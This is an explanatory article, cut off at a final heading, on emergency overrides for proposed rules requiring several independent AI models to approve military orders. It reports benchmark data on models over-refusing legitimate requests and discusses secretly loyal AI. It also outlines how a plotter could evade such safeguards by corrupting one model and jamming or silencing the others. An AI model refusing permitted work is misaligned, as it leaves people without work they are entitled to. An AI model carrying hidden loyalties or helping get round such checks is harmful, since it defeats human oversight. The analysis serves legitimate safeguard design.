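# Emergency overrides of rules that require several AI models to agree

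## What a multi-model agreement rule is, and what an override does to it

A multi-model agreement rule is a proposed safeguard for armed forces that run on artificial intelligence. It allows drones, robots and other automated weapons to act on an order only after a set number of independently built AI models have judged the order legitimate. The rule is meant to prevent a seizure, in which a small group takes control of the state or its armed forces without lawful authority. Because the models will sometimes refuse orders they should approve, designers have to decide whether to allow an override, which is an authorised procedure for pushing a refused order through in an emergency.

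A multi-model agreement rule lets an order through only if enough AI models approve it. Its main setting is the threshold, written k-of-n, which means that at least k of the n models must approve. A two-of-three rule needs approval from any two of three models, while a three-of-three rule needs all three. Because models can err, the rule may block a legitimate order (a false block) or approve an illegitimate one (a false approval). Raising k makes false approvals rarer and false blocks more common.

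### The check that automation removes

Coups have always needed people to carry them out. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI strategy research group Forethought, starts from the point that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. According to the report, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

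Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explained why that expectation matters so much in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so in a crisis they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup will succeed. They take the radio station, announce a victory in believable terms and occupy some important buildings, and the lack of opposition then makes their claim more convincing. A tenth of the army can win this way even when most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how the rest feel. Plots are fragile for the same reason, since open refusals weaken the impression that everyone has gone along. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 follow-up,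 counts the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 as a check of this kind.

A robot refuses only what somebody has trained or programmed it to refuse. Davidson said in the interview that current US law might allow the military to program its robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Forethought expects leaders to push for something like this, and they would have a reasonable case, since the head of state is often the formal head of the military. A looming war would cut short the testing of the robots. Forethought's argument about coups assumes AI far more capable than that of early 2025, which could run robots that fully replace soldiers. It doesn't assume an entirely automated military, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

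A concurrence requirement is meant to restore several separate judgements between an order and the use of force. The number of machines gives no protection by itself, because ten thousand robots running copies of one model supply only one judgement. Three models trained separately by three companies might supply three. Davidson reasons that if one company's system has a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve a particular person), this gives no strong reason to think that another company's system has it too. But three is far fewer than the thousands of people in a human army who might refuse a plotter's orders, and under a two-of-three rule the plotter has to corrupt or deceive only two models.

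### One order, with and without an override

Suppose a state applies a two-of-three rule to its armed drones, using models from companies A, B and C. Gunmen attack a power station, and an army commander wants drones to drive them off.

1. The commander writes the order, stating the target, the place, the force allowed, the end time and the legal authority.
2. A release gate, which is a simple program sitting between the commander and the drones, sends the order and the supporting evidence to all three models.
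3. Each model checks, without seeing the others' answers, whether the commander holds the authority claimed, whether the law allows this use of force and whether the evidence fits the order. It returns a signed approval or a refusal with reasons.
4. The gate counts the valid approvals. Once it has two, it passes the order to the drones.
5. The drones' controllers check the signatures again and carry out the order. The gate sends a record to the supervising body, perhaps a court or a legislative committee.

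The gate is an interlock, a device that physically or logically prevents an action while conditions are unsafe. It only counts how many models agree. The third step is the hard part, and there is no settled account of how a model should do it. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when the system lacks the context to judge, and offers several approaches with serious objections to each.

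Suppose instead that Model A approves the order, Model B refuses because the decree the commander cites expired the night before, and Model C doesn't answer because the attack has cut its data link. The gate has one approval and needs two. If B doesn't change its answer and C stays disconnected, the result is deadlock, a state in which nobody can obtain the required approvals and nothing can be decided.

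The commander turns to the invoker, the person or body entitled to trigger the override, who in this example is the defence minister. The minister reads B's objection, decides that the order is lawful anyway and enters a credential. The gate verifies the credential and checks that the order falls within the override's scope, the set of actions it permits. If the designers included a delay period, the gate waits for a fixed time during which others can object. It then releases the order, and the drones accept the minister's signature in place of the missing approval. The override ends automatically at its expiry unless somebody renews it.

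In the first case two models had to agree with the commander, while in the second a minister had to agree and the models' answers became advice. For that order the state is again trusting an official, so its protection depends on the minister's judgement and the security of the minister's credential. The change also affects other orders, because drones that can accept a minister's signature have two routes to release, and a person planning a seizure can pick the easier one.

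A bypass is any way round a safeguard, authorised or not, and an override is one kind. A plotter could also hack the mechanism that checks for agreement, keep honest evidence from the models, or swap them for more compliant ones. Forethought raises the possibility that military leaders could use AI to craft justifications that persuade military AI systems to support a coup. A design without an override would still be vulnerable to all of these other bypasses.

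### What Forethought recommends

Forethought's 2025 report relies on approval by people and does not require several AI models to agree. Its central rule for military AI is that no single individual should be able to control enough of it to stage a coup, and it describes two ways to achieve this. One keeps the ordinary chain of command, with junior officers each controlling a small group of weapons, so a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several high-ranking officials have approved. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

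Forethought wants developers to train military AI systems to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. It also wants several independent providers to supply these systems, so that one provider with subverted systems could not carry out a coup. It adds that having several providers helps little if they all rely on AI from a single project, because that project could subvert all of their systems. In arguing against a single centralised AI project, it notes that separate projects of similar ability could deploy systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

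Letting a second model monitor the first is a weaker check than requiring its consent. Davidson came closest to a cross-model rule in the AXRP interview, where he suggested that an OpenAI system might control a robot while an Anthropic system could shut it down. This resembles a two-of-two rule, except that the robot keeps operating if the second model is silent, whereas a two-of-two rule would keep it from acting until both models agreed.

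The stronger idea draws on Forethought's report but adds something Forethought does not propose, a veto for a group of models that binds the officials above them. The argument for it is that a head of state can dismiss or frighten reluctant officials, and a general can find out in advance which colleagues will go along. A large drawback is that the veto goes to software that nobody has shown to have sound judgement in unclear constitutional cases. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with those decisions.

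To handle ambiguous rules, Forethought considers training AI systems to defer to a committee that interprets them, but warns that full deference could allow the committee to stage a coup. Courts do not have that power today, because people would stop obeying a court that issued sufficiently unreasonable judgments. An override creates the same risk as the committee if the drones always accept the invoker's signature.

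Forethought warns that overly cautious rules could slow work down badly, which would make them harder to put in place and "easier for power-seeking actors to remove." In the 2026 follow-up, Forethought accepts that some of its own proposals may slow adoption. It prefers safeguards that leave capability mostly intact, arguing that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. This is a serious problem for a concurrence requirement, because every false block is a legitimate argument for abolishing the rule, and people with bad motives can use that argument too.

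An override makes the rule easier to live with and so may keep it from being abolished, but it gives a potential usurper some of what abolition would have given. Forethought also argues that even removable safeguards are worth having, because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if an opening arose. That argument counts against a standing override, because repealing a rule takes effort and attracts attention, whereas an opportunist could use an existing override immediately.

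### Stopping force, and doing nothing

The minister's override permits force that the rule would hold back, while other overrides stop force that the models have already approved. For example, Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as its developers intended. Davidson's second model, which can shut the robot down, serves a similar purpose.

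An override that stops weapons is mostly safe where accidents are concerned, since misuse leaves the weapons idle. But anyone who can switch off the units that would resist a coup can help the plotters without releasing any force. Davidson told AXRP that ten per cent of an automated force would be enough for a coup if it were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other ninety per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks the military's AI systems, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law.

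Governments already care who holds such a switch. NSPM-11, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over limits on military use of the company's models. According to a summary hosted by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, the memorandum calls for guarantees that no supplier or adversary can switch off, weaken or alter a system in the field without the federal government's knowledge and agreement. Such guarantees would guard against a company executive turning off a country's defences, but they would also remove one outside means of stopping a government that misuses its own weapons.

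A fallback state is what the system defaults to when the models fail to agree and nobody uses an override. A fallback happens automatically, while an override needs a person who makes the decision and can answer for it later. At the power station, the designers might have the drones hold their position, continue with the last approved order or leave the job to human troops. Forethought suggests, more speculatively, that only the human army should deal with a domestic insurrection by humans, which would bring back people who can refuse orders.

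Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, say that a military system that depends on commercial models may be safer if it fails closed, blocking action whenever a model is unavailable, than if it fails open and lets the action proceed. But they call a system that fails closed "strategically brittle" if nothing can take the missing model's place. For a concurrence requirement, failing open would defeat the purpose, because a plotter could jam the models until they were unable to agree, and the force would be released with no invoker and no name in the record. Failing closed runs into the problem of Davidson's ten per cent, because if most of the force stands still, the part that moves wins.

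### Whether any state runs such a rule

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to require AI models to agree before it uses armed force. Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) describes military AI in use for targeting, war-gaming, maintenance forecasts and logistics, none of which gives a model a veto over an order.

The United States publishes more than most countries, and its policy is not heading toward multi-model agreement rules. Only a Defense Department directive governs its autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind that directive at any time, as Forethought notes in the 2026 follow-up. The follow-up presents multi-party authorisation as an idea for others to develop. The directive may soon change. In a client note, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects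 the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons, perhaps radically.

The Pentagon is bringing its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027 for its initial operational capability. The memo's mission statement is about building cheap unmanned forces quickly and in quantity. A written safeguard would not guarantee compliance. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

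A concurrence requirement is very different from Wei and Shu's design, in which commercial models only advise, state-owned software controls what happens to their output, and designated people authorise any action. Authorised staff can reject or override a model's output without disrupting the work, so overruling the models is routine and needs no emergency procedure. Wei and Shu want to protect the state from its suppliers, whereas a concurrence requirement is meant to protect the public from whoever commands the state's weapons.

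A state could run such a rule in secret or falsely claim to run one, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts AI with arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by its neutron readings. A model's weights and code give no comparable sign of whether it would follow a launch order that its developers had told it to refuse.

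The evidence on overrides therefore has to come from other systems, each of which matches only part of the problem. Factories have interlocks that can be defeated, and hospitals let staff bypass access controls in an emergency. Most of these workers are trying to get their jobs done, so their record is much more useful for studying habit and drift than for studying a determined plotter. Computer systems that require several approvals before money moves face thieves and enforce a threshold much as the release gate would, but the thieves don't usually control military forces. Constitutional emergency powers involve the relevant adversary, a leader who may want to stay in office unlawfully. But those powers have so far depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse, so judging from the constitutional record may lead us to underestimate the danger once the forces are automated.

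## How agreement rules cause deadlock and delay

In the power-station example, a lawful order was not carried out because of two ordinary faults, one model's refusal and another's lost data link. How often a state would face that situation depends on how often each model fails, how many approvals the rule requires and whether the models tend to fail together.

### The arithmetic of false blocks

Let b be the probability that a model wrongly refuses a legitimate order. Suppose for now that the n models err independently, so that one model's mistake makes another's no more likely. Under unanimity every model must approve, which happens with probability (1 − b)^n. The chance of a false block is therefore

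1 − (1 − b)^n

A k-of-n rule tolerates n − k refusals and blocks the order at the next one. Its chance of a false block is the sum of the probabilities of every number of refusals, j, from n − k + 1 up to n:

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n − j)

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the n models refuse. When k equals n, the sum gives the same answer as the unanimity formula.

If five models each wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate orders (an illustrative figure), and their errors are independent, all five approve a legitimate order with probability 0.97^5, or about 0.859. A unanimity rule therefore blocks about 14% of legitimate orders. A four-of-five rule blocks an order only if at least two models refuse, which happens about 0.85% of the time. A three-of-five rule blocks one only if at least three refuse, which happens about 0.026% of the time.

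When five models must all agree, an error rate that looks tolerable in one model blocks one lawful order in seven. Commanders would often run into false blocks and would soon ask for an override. Adding models makes this worse if the rule stays unanimous. Ten models with the same error rate would block 26% of lawful orders.

Lowering the threshold also makes false approvals more common. Suppose each model wrongly approves 10% of illegitimate orders, again independently. Unanimity would let through one illegitimate order in 100,000, four-of-five about one in 2,200, and three-of-five about one in 117. In this example, going from unanimity to three-of-five makes false blocks about 550 times rarer and false approvals about 850 times more common.

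### Silence and slow answers

A release gate that fails closed treats a missing answer as a refusal. If each model is unreachable with probability u, the chance that it withholds approval from a legitimate order rises from b to 1 − (1 − u)(1 − b). If b is 3% and u is 2%, that chance is 4.94%. Requiring all five models to approve then stops 224 in 1,000 legitimate orders, while requiring four stops 22 and requiring three stops about one.

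These averages spread outages over time, but a real outage removes one model for hours or days. During that time, a four-of-five rule requires all four remaining models to agree, and it stops 115 orders in 1,000 instead of eight or nine. A three-of-five rule requires three of the remaining four and stops about five in 1,000. Under a unanimity rule, a single outage blocks every order until somebody repairs the link.

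Unanimity also causes more delay than a k-of-n rule. The gate has to wait for the slowest model on every order under unanimity, but only for the kth approval under a k-of-n rule. Suppose each model independently answers within ten seconds 95% of the time and no model refuses anything. All five will answer in time only 77% of the time, so almost a quarter of orders would be late under unanimity. About 2.3% would be late under four-of-five and 0.12% under three-of-five.

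Designers can set a deadline after which a model's silence counts as refusal. A short deadline can block an order only because a model was slow to answer, while a long one keeps the commander waiting. Much of the delay would probably come from people. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Five models could probably keep up with fast targeting, but a refusal would slow the process because an officer would have to read the objection, find the missing evidence and submit the order again.

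### Errors that models share

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the models decide independently. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. In the power-station design, one gate also sends all five models the same order and evidence, so if the evidence omits a newly issued decree, all five may refuse for the same reason.

In the table column where models share a third of their errors, a common fault makes all five refuse 1% of legitimate orders, and their other errors are independent. Each model still wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate orders in total. The last column keeps the errors independent but raises b to 20%.

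Legitimate orders blocked per 1,000 (illustrative figures, five models)

| Rule | Independent errors, b = 3% | With 2% outages added | A third of errors shared | All errors shared | Independent errors, b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | 141 | 224 | 106 | 30 | 672 |
| 4-of-5 | 8.5 | 22 | 14 | 30 | 263 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.26 | 1.1 | 10 | 30 | 58 |

A unanimity rule blocks fewer orders when the models share errors, because several refusals fall on the same order instead of stopping several different ones. But a three-of-five rule blocks about 40 times as many orders once the models share a third of their errors. Lowering the threshold is therefore much less effective against shared faults than random ones. The case for an override is strongest when all five models refuse an order, because even a one-of-five rule can't release it.

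False blocks may also rise in a crisis. The orders differ from those used in testing, reports from the scene conflict, and the legal authority may be hours old or in dispute. A model trained to be cautious will refuse more often when it is unsure. If b rose from 3% to 20%, unanimity would stop two-thirds of legitimate orders. The three-of-five rate would rise more than 200-fold, to about one lawful order in 17, because that rule blocks an order only when at least three models err at once, and the chance of that grows roughly with the cube of b. A state that tested its rule in quiet times could therefore find it almost flawless and discover the problem only in an emergency. Because all the models would receive the same confused information, shared errors would probably push the rate higher.

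Nobody can identify these refusals as false at the time, because an attempt to seize power would also reach the models as an unusual order, given on doubtful authority during an emergency. Training the models to be more permissive in a crisis would reduce false refusals, but it would also help anyone attempting to seize power.

### What current models refuse

Two benchmarks published in 2026 offer the closest measurements, and their numbers are very far apart.

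*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones. US Army veterans wrote the main set of 221 questions, aiming for realistic, common requests that current models were likely to refuse. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a separate AI model then judged whether the flagged responses were refusals, evasions or admissions of ignorance. Among the public models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 both refused 45.1%, and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%.

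If five independent models each refused 45% of legitimate orders, a unanimity rule would block 95% of those orders and a three-of-five rule would block 41%. But the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would refuse an average military order. The team works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and so has a commercial reason to show that general-purpose models fall short.

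*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. AI models drafted the questions from official texts, and people checked them and removed violent wording. The refusals tended to be on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must treat detainees, and words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of them.

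The two results probably differ largely because the tasks differ. Choosing a multiple-choice answer about a rule is different from answering a soldier's open question about weapons or terrorist tactics. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of the public models on the veterans' questions, yet Johns and colleagues single it out for refusing in nine of their twelve categories. A model's refusal rate on one kind of request therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a state would have to measure b on complete orders with their evidence attached. Both papers predate the newest models.

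A model can cause a false block by misreading the law as well as by refusing. In Johns and colleagues' test, the best models answered 95.4% of questions correctly and the worst 81.1%. One question concerns an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer allows the attack only if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model that chose the wrong answer that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful would block legitimate orders. The other wrong answer, that these civilians have no protection, would lead a model to approve illegitimate ones. Even the stronger models scored lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees, which suggests that some of their errors overlap.

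The veterans' benchmark contains more direct evidence of shared behaviour. EdgeRunner 20B, a military model that EdgeRunner built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 96.7% of the questions, and gpt-oss-20b itself refused 97.0%. The two models illustrate Forethought's warning about separate suppliers that depend on a single AI project. EdgeRunner's military model based on Mistral Small, a French company's model, refused 33.8%.

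The judge models had trouble too. When FitzGerald and colleagues used one without the phrase search, it often marked complete answers as refusals. The violent content had apparently triggered the judge's own safety training, which interfered with its assessment. A model that checks orders to use force might have the same problem, because it would read violent material all day. After the team restored the phrase search, three judge models gave the same label at least 98.6% of the time. The team had not yet compared those labels with human ones, so it's unclear how often all three were wrong together.

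### The liberum veto and the confederations

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth conducted the best-known political experiment with unanimity. Under the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto"), any deputy in the Sejm, its parliament, could end the session by calling out "I do not allow it." The nobles justified this by their equality, since each deputy represented a region and overruling even one region seemed to deny its equal standing. From the mid-17th century, an objection to one item also cancelled everything else that Sejm had passed, because its laws counted as a single whole.

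At first the Sejm's unanimity rule was workable, because colleagues usually persuaded or frightened a lone objector into giving way. Over time this became less common. In 1669 a veto broke up a Sejm before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a Sejm collapsed before the deputies had elected a presiding officer. Of about 150 sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and vetoes ended 32 of those. Over some thirty years around the reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm passed any laws.

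The unanimity formula makes this less surprising. If each of 170 deputies had a 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object 82% of the time. Russia and Prussia also paid deputies to veto reforms, and they needed to bribe only one deputy to block a reform.

The nobles had a recognised way around the liberum veto. They could form a confederation, a sworn and often armed association that pursued a cause or acted in place of the state's authorities. Confederations decided by majority, and the veto did not apply when the Sejm itself met as one. This was in effect an override that suspended the unanimity rule for every subject at once, and any group that could gather enough nobles and, often, enough soldiers could invoke it.

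Outside powers learned to use confederations. In 1767 the Russian ambassador organised one at Radom. With Russian troops in Warsaw, the confederated Sejm that followed wrote the liberum veto into the country's fundamental laws. Russia thus used the override to protect the rule that kept causing deadlock. In 1773 another confederation let the Sejm accept the First Partition, in which Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of the country, without the risk that one deputy would veto the treaty.

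Reformers also used a confederated Sejm to adopt the constitution of 3 May 1791, which introduced majority rule and abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. The next year, opponents formed a new confederation at Targowica with Russian backing, and the Russian army invaded to support it. At Grodno in 1793, the last confederated Sejm approved the Second Partition under Russian and Prussian pressure, and two years later the state ceased to exist.

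The liberum veto wasn't the only cause of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth's collapse, since the country also had a weak army and three strong neighbours. The veto was meant to stop kings from becoming absolute rulers, and it arguably helped to do so. But it gave no protection against an adversary who could bribe one deputy to block a decision, then use troops to back a confederation, where the veto didn't apply, and force a decision through. An adversary could use a similar combination against a rule that requires several AI models to agree but has a broad override. The comparison is weaker on the cause of deadlock, because Polish deputies had interests and could take bribes, whereas most false blocks by AI models would come from mistakes.

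### The European Union's way round a national veto

In December 2025 the European Union got around a unanimity rule without anything resembling a seizure of power. EU governments had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, most of it held by the Belgian company Euroclear. The EU decides foreign policy, including sanctions, unanimously, so all 27 governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months. Without renewal the freeze would end, so one refusal could have freed the money. Hungary had threatened to refuse in the past.

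On 12 December the Council, where the national governments vote, moved the freeze to a different legal basis. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows measures suited to "the economic situation" by qualified majority, normally 55% of the states with 65% of the population. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) therefore presents the freeze as protection for Europe's economy. According to the regulation, Russia would spend any returned money on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, and both would cause further economic damage.

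Accounts of Hungary's part in this conflict differ. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), by Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp, reports that the Council adopted the regulation against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia. *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, says that Hungary and its partners chose not to object. The Council voted in writing, and Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) states that the Council presidency can start a written vote only if all member states agree to one. Hungary may have accepted the procedure and then voted against the measure, which would explain the difference.

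Hungary does not seem to have stayed silent in any broader sense. Its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the step unlawful on the day of the vote. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) records that Hungary later asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation.

Hungary has a serious legal argument. Leichsenring and Popp contend that the freeze is a sanction presented as an economic measure, with almost the same wording as the earlier one, and that EU law forbids using another treaty article to avoid the foreign-policy procedure. A reader replied on the same page that the EU's top court has allowed economic laws to pursue foreign-policy aims. Leichsenring and Popp accept that, but answer that a law's main purpose decides which procedure applies.

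This differs from a seizure in several ways. Elected governments representing most of the EU's population made the decision and published the text. The measure covers one set of assets, does not change who owns them and can be reversed. The losing side and Russia's central bank could both go to court. РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), a Russian legal news report, shows that the bank's case was still in progress in October 2026, when the court let 12 member states join it. Judges might have had less power to review the measure if the governments had kept it within foreign policy. In September 2026 the General Court (2026) ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a separate decision to send income from the frozen assets to Ukraine's armed forces, because that decision was so closely tied to strategic foreign-policy choices.

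Even so, the exception went further than the problem required. Under unanimity, the freeze could have lapsed every six months, but the new regulation has no expiry date. The Commission must review it every year, beginning by the end of 2026, but the freeze ends only after Russia stops the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. Ending it also takes a new qualified majority. Without agreement, the assets now stay frozen instead of being released. Leichsenring and Popp point out that five earlier Article 122 regulations dealing with the war all had time limits.

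Using Article 122 removed other checks as well. The European Parliament has no vote under the article, and only nine days passed between the Commission's proposal and the law. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the case should set no precedent. Three days after the vote, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested using the same article for a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen money. The governments funded the loan another way, but Article 122 has been used more often since 2022. Kreilinger counts five regulations under it from 2010 until 2022, six in 2022 and 2023, and two more in 2025. He also warns that an outvoted Hungary might retaliate by vetoing everything that still needs unanimity, which would create new deadlocks.

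### When deadlock changes the rule itself

An ordinary Sejm could not abolish Poland's liberum veto if one deputy objected, and EU governments can move foreign policy to majority voting only by unanimous agreement. A majority that wanted to act quickly therefore had little reason to start by reforming the rule. It looked instead for an existing procedure where the veto did not apply, and found one in the confederation in Poland and in Article 122 in the EU. Weimar Germany's presidents had a similar option in Article 48 of the constitution, which let them govern by emergency decree when parliament could not produce a majority.

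Changing the rule took much longer, because deadlock had to continue until many people blamed the rule itself and not just the latest objector. In Poland that took more than a century, and the reformers still needed a confederation to pass the change. The EU is at an earlier stage. Nine months after the Article 122 vote, eleven governments were asking the EU to explore majority voting in foreign policy, according to Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026). In their letter, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*, they warn that otherwise "we will have legitimacy but no strength". The Article 122 exception hadn't satisfied them, perhaps because it requires an economic justification, which many foreign-policy disputes don't offer.

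The effect of a concurrence requirement depends heavily on who may change the number of models that must agree, and how. If a unanimity rule blocked one routine order in seven, there would be plenty of evidence of the problem within months, and a legislature able to amend the threshold by ordinary law could lower it to four of five without any emergency. A rare block in the middle of an attack is different, because there is one urgent order, no time to legislate and strong pressure for an exception on the spot. If the threshold is very hard to amend, commanders will also use the override for routine orders, and a plotter's use of it will be harder to notice.

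## The forms an override can take

The defence minister at the power station used a single human key, which is one of six main forms of override. Designers could also lower the number of approvals required, count a model's failure to respond as approval, give a commander authority in advance to override the rule, replace the model that refused, or let senior officials waive the rule. Any of these could get the drones moving, but they differ in who has to act and in how much of the rule still applies the next day.

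### A lower threshold

A release gate can have a second, lower threshold for emergencies. Under a four-of-five rule, for example, the minister might be able to lower the requirement to three-of-five for a day. The models still judge every order, so this form keeps more of the safeguard than the others. It works well against occasional errors and broken links, but it can't release an order that all five models refuse.

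Each reduction in the number of approvals required makes false approvals much more common. If each model again independently approves 10% of illegitimate orders, a three-of-five rule lets through one in 117, a two-of-five rule one in 12, and a one-of-five rule about two in five.

The gate could also lower the threshold by itself, perhaps by requiring approval from all but one of the models it can reach. This avoids deadlock when a link fails, but it also lets anyone who can cut links lower the threshold. With two links down, the gate needs two approvals out of three and lets through one illegitimate order in 36. With three links down, it needs one out of two and lets through about one in five. A plotter who had corrupted a single model could get any order approved by cutting off three of the others.

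The US Air Force has long used a threshold to control its Minuteman nuclear missiles. In each underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, written for the Air Force, explains that turning the keys sends one launch vote, and that a launch requires votes from two separate crews. The system is meant to provide both "positive control", the ability to launch whenever the president orders it, and "nuclear surety", the prevention of any launch without that order. In a concurrence requirement, these aims correspond to avoiding false blocks and false approvals, respectively.

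In the Air Force's Minuteman system, a dissenting crew can try to inhibit a launch from its launch centre, but Wiese reports that several other centres together can override it. Even if someone compromised every crew, the Air Force could still launch the missiles by radio from an aircraft. But the crews check only that the order really came from the president, not whether it is lawful. Judging lawfulness is the hard part of a concurrence requirement, so the Minuteman system is a better guide to counting votes than to judging legitimacy.

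### A single human key

A single key like the minister's is quick and simple, and it still works when all the models have made the same mistake. Factories have long had rough equivalents. At a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois, for example, one worker could use an emergency air hose to open a valve that an interlock was holding shut.

The protection the rule gives then depends on who holds the override key. If the head of state holds it, the rule doesn't protect against a head of state who wants to stay in power unlawfully. The Minuteman missile system has this gap by design. Its launch crews can stop a rogue officer, but only the president can authorise a launch, and the crews don't vote on that decision. Giving the key to a judge or an opposition leader would close the gap, but that person might be hard to reach in an attack and might know little about military operations. A plotter could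 also steal the key or threaten its holder.

Some financial software has a single key with a much smaller scope. In 2024, Liqwid, an online lending system, gave its core team a one-signature "kill switch" that could halt the market within 5 to 15 minutes if the system's price data failed. A separate group could also pause the system, but only with four signatures. A thief could use the kill switch to stop the market but not to take the money. The harm from misusing a key that releases armed force has no such limit unless its designers also restrict which orders it can release.

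### Silence that counts as consent

A timeout counts a model's failure to respond within a set period as approval, so nobody has to invoke the override. At the power station, a ten-minute timeout would have counted the disconnected Model C as approving. Together with Model A's approval, that would have released the drones over Model B's objection.

Diplomats use a human version of the timeout called the silence procedure. NATO officials circulate a draft decision with a deadline, and the alliance adopts it if no member objects in time. This is reasonable because every delegation has received the draft and can stop it with a short letter. A model on a jammed link can neither receive a proposal nor object to it, so a timeout, like a gate that fails open, lets the action go ahead without that model's review.

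A more careful design would require at least one real approval and let any refusal stop the countdown. The Minuteman system apparently had a similar rule for when only one launch centre survived an attack. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a prominent writer on nuclear command, a single vote started a timer, and the missiles launched when it ran out unless another centre sent a command to stop them. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* instead treats agreement from a second launch centre or an aircraft as essential to a launch. Blair's account is decades old, and the present arrangement may differ.

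The timer would have let a lone surviving crew carry out a president's order, but it would also have let a lone rogue crew launch if the other centres were dead, distracted or unable to communicate. If a rule requiring several models to agree had a similar timeout, a plotter could get around it by corrupting one model and silencing the rest. A delay period differs from a timeout in that it starts only when a named invoker triggers an override.

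### Authority given in advance

The minister may be dead or out of reach when an attack begins. A state can prepare for this by authorising certain officers, months or years ahead, to override the models under stated conditions.

President Dwight Eisenhower made this kind of arrangement for nuclear weapons. In May 1957 he authorised senior commanders to use them in some circumstances without a specific order from him, and by the end of 1959 they had detailed instructions. They could act if the United States or its forces were attacked and there was no time to get a decision from the president or a lawful successor. A surprise Soviet strike on Washington might otherwise have left nobody able to order a response.

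The arrangement outlasted Eisenhower's presidency. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the delegation in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version in 1964. Documents proving that the delegation existed became public only in 1998.

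No commander ever used the authority, but that is little evidence of how safe it was, because the conditions for using it never arose. Its weakness was that the commander decided whether those conditions had been met. A commander who wanted to act could decide too quickly that the president was unreachable. A plotter could make the president unreachable by cutting the line, which would also stop the president from withdrawing the authority.

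Advance authority can also cover a type of action instead of a person. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on autonomous weapons, exempts some weapons from its senior review. These weapons must defend bases, crewed ships or similar sites against sudden or massed attacks, have an operator supervising them, and fire only at objects such as incoming missiles. A concurrence requirement could include a similar exemption that lets drones shoot down missiles without asking the models. Because the exemption wouldn't allow attacks on people, a plotter would gain little from it, but it also wouldn't have helped at the power station, where the attackers were human.

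### Replacing the model that refused

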